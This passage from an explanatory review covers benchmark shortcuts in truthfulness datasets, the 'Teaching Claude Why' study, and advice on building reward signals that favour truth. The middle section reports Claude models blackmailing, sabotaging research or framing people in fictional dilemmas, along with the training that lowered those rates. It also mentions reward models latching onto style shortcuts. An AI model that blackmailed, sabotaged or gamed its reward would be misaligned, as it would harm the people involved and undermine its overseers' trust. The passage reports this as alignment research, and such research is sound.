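Namjoo and colleagues reduced the signal by removing the question pairs that contributed most to it. They refitted the program after each removal, and at the end they restored any pair that did no harm. The six features do barely better than guessing on the 476 of 790 pairs that remained. The ranking of 14 language models stayed much the same, so the shortcut may not have distorted comparisons between models much.

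It did affect classifiers trained on the answers. The team tested them on 131 new pairs generated by a language model and checked by people. In each pair, the false answer has cues typical of true answers, such as an opening "no", and the true answer is a bare assertion. A classifier built on a small Llama model and trained on the full benchmark was right on 27% of these pairs. When trained on the cleaned set, it was right on 45%, which is still worse than guessing. Five of the nine types of classifier clearly improved, although no labels were corrected.

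Other tests, such as HaluEval, have larger leaks. HaluEval pairs accurate answers with invented ones, and the invented answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the accurate ones. The same six features separate them with an AUC of 0.973. A hallucination detector with a similar score on this test may only be measuring answer length.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

Correct labels can also produce good behaviour that is too narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where the model can get what it wants by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

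Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, with example answers in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers also explained the ethical reasons, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data. But training on dilemmas close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations.

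They then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This matched the improvement on the original test with only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of test-like dilemmas, and gave the best overall result on the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Misbehaviour on the test was 19% when the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its written principles.

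The pattern resembles that of news classifiers that do well on familiar outlets and worse on new ones, but the causes differ. Every example in Kutasov and colleagues' first dataset showed the right behaviour, whereas many outlet labels are wrong. The study also measures behaviour, and a model can behave well and still get its facts wrong.

Two other findings fit the persona hypothesis. Claude misbehaved more when the story gave the AI another name, as if part of its training applied only to the character called Claude. Training on documents about its principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching the reasons for good behaviour makes it carry over to new situations, but they say they don't fully understand why their methods work. The advice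 data differed from the test-like data in several ways, and the audits cover a limited set of situations.

### Lessons for building a truthfulness signal

A training signal meant to reward truth needs a judge with access to the relevant evidence. For an answer about Moore's lawsuit, the judge should have the court filing. If the judge has only the answer, adding more judges and training pairs will mostly give a better measure of how convincing the answer sounds.

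The training pairs should also vary style and truth separately. For the lawsuit, this requires at least four answers: the correct sum in plain and in polished prose, and a wrong sum in both. Using only plain true answers and polished false ones would teach the opposite shortcut, and the reward model might end up favoring plain prose, as SOLAR does. The same four answers can also be used to test the reward model. The difference between the average scores of the true and false answers measures how much truth affects the score, and the difference between the averages for polished and plain answers measures the effect of style.

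Source information is more useful as a model's input than as its prediction target. The model should learn each source's record from checked statements, and training should include many cases where a good source is wrong or a poor one is right. A few exceptions may not be enough, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model still relied on the tag over the evidence when 5% of the cases contradicted the tag.

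Developers also need a test that they never use to choose data or methods. It should differ from the training examples in topic, format and source, because a model can make fewer errors on familiar cases either by becoming more truthful or by learning what those cases look like.

Finally, training has to reward the model for admitting when it doesn't know. In Wen and colleagues' story task, the model had to pick one of two answers and defend it, even when its shortened story didn't settle the question. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and "the passage doesn't say" scores *c*. A model that would be right with probability *q* scores higher on average by admitting ignorance whenever *q* is below *c*. A pure guess between two options is right half the time, so *c* has to be above 0.5 for admitting ignorance to score better than guessing.
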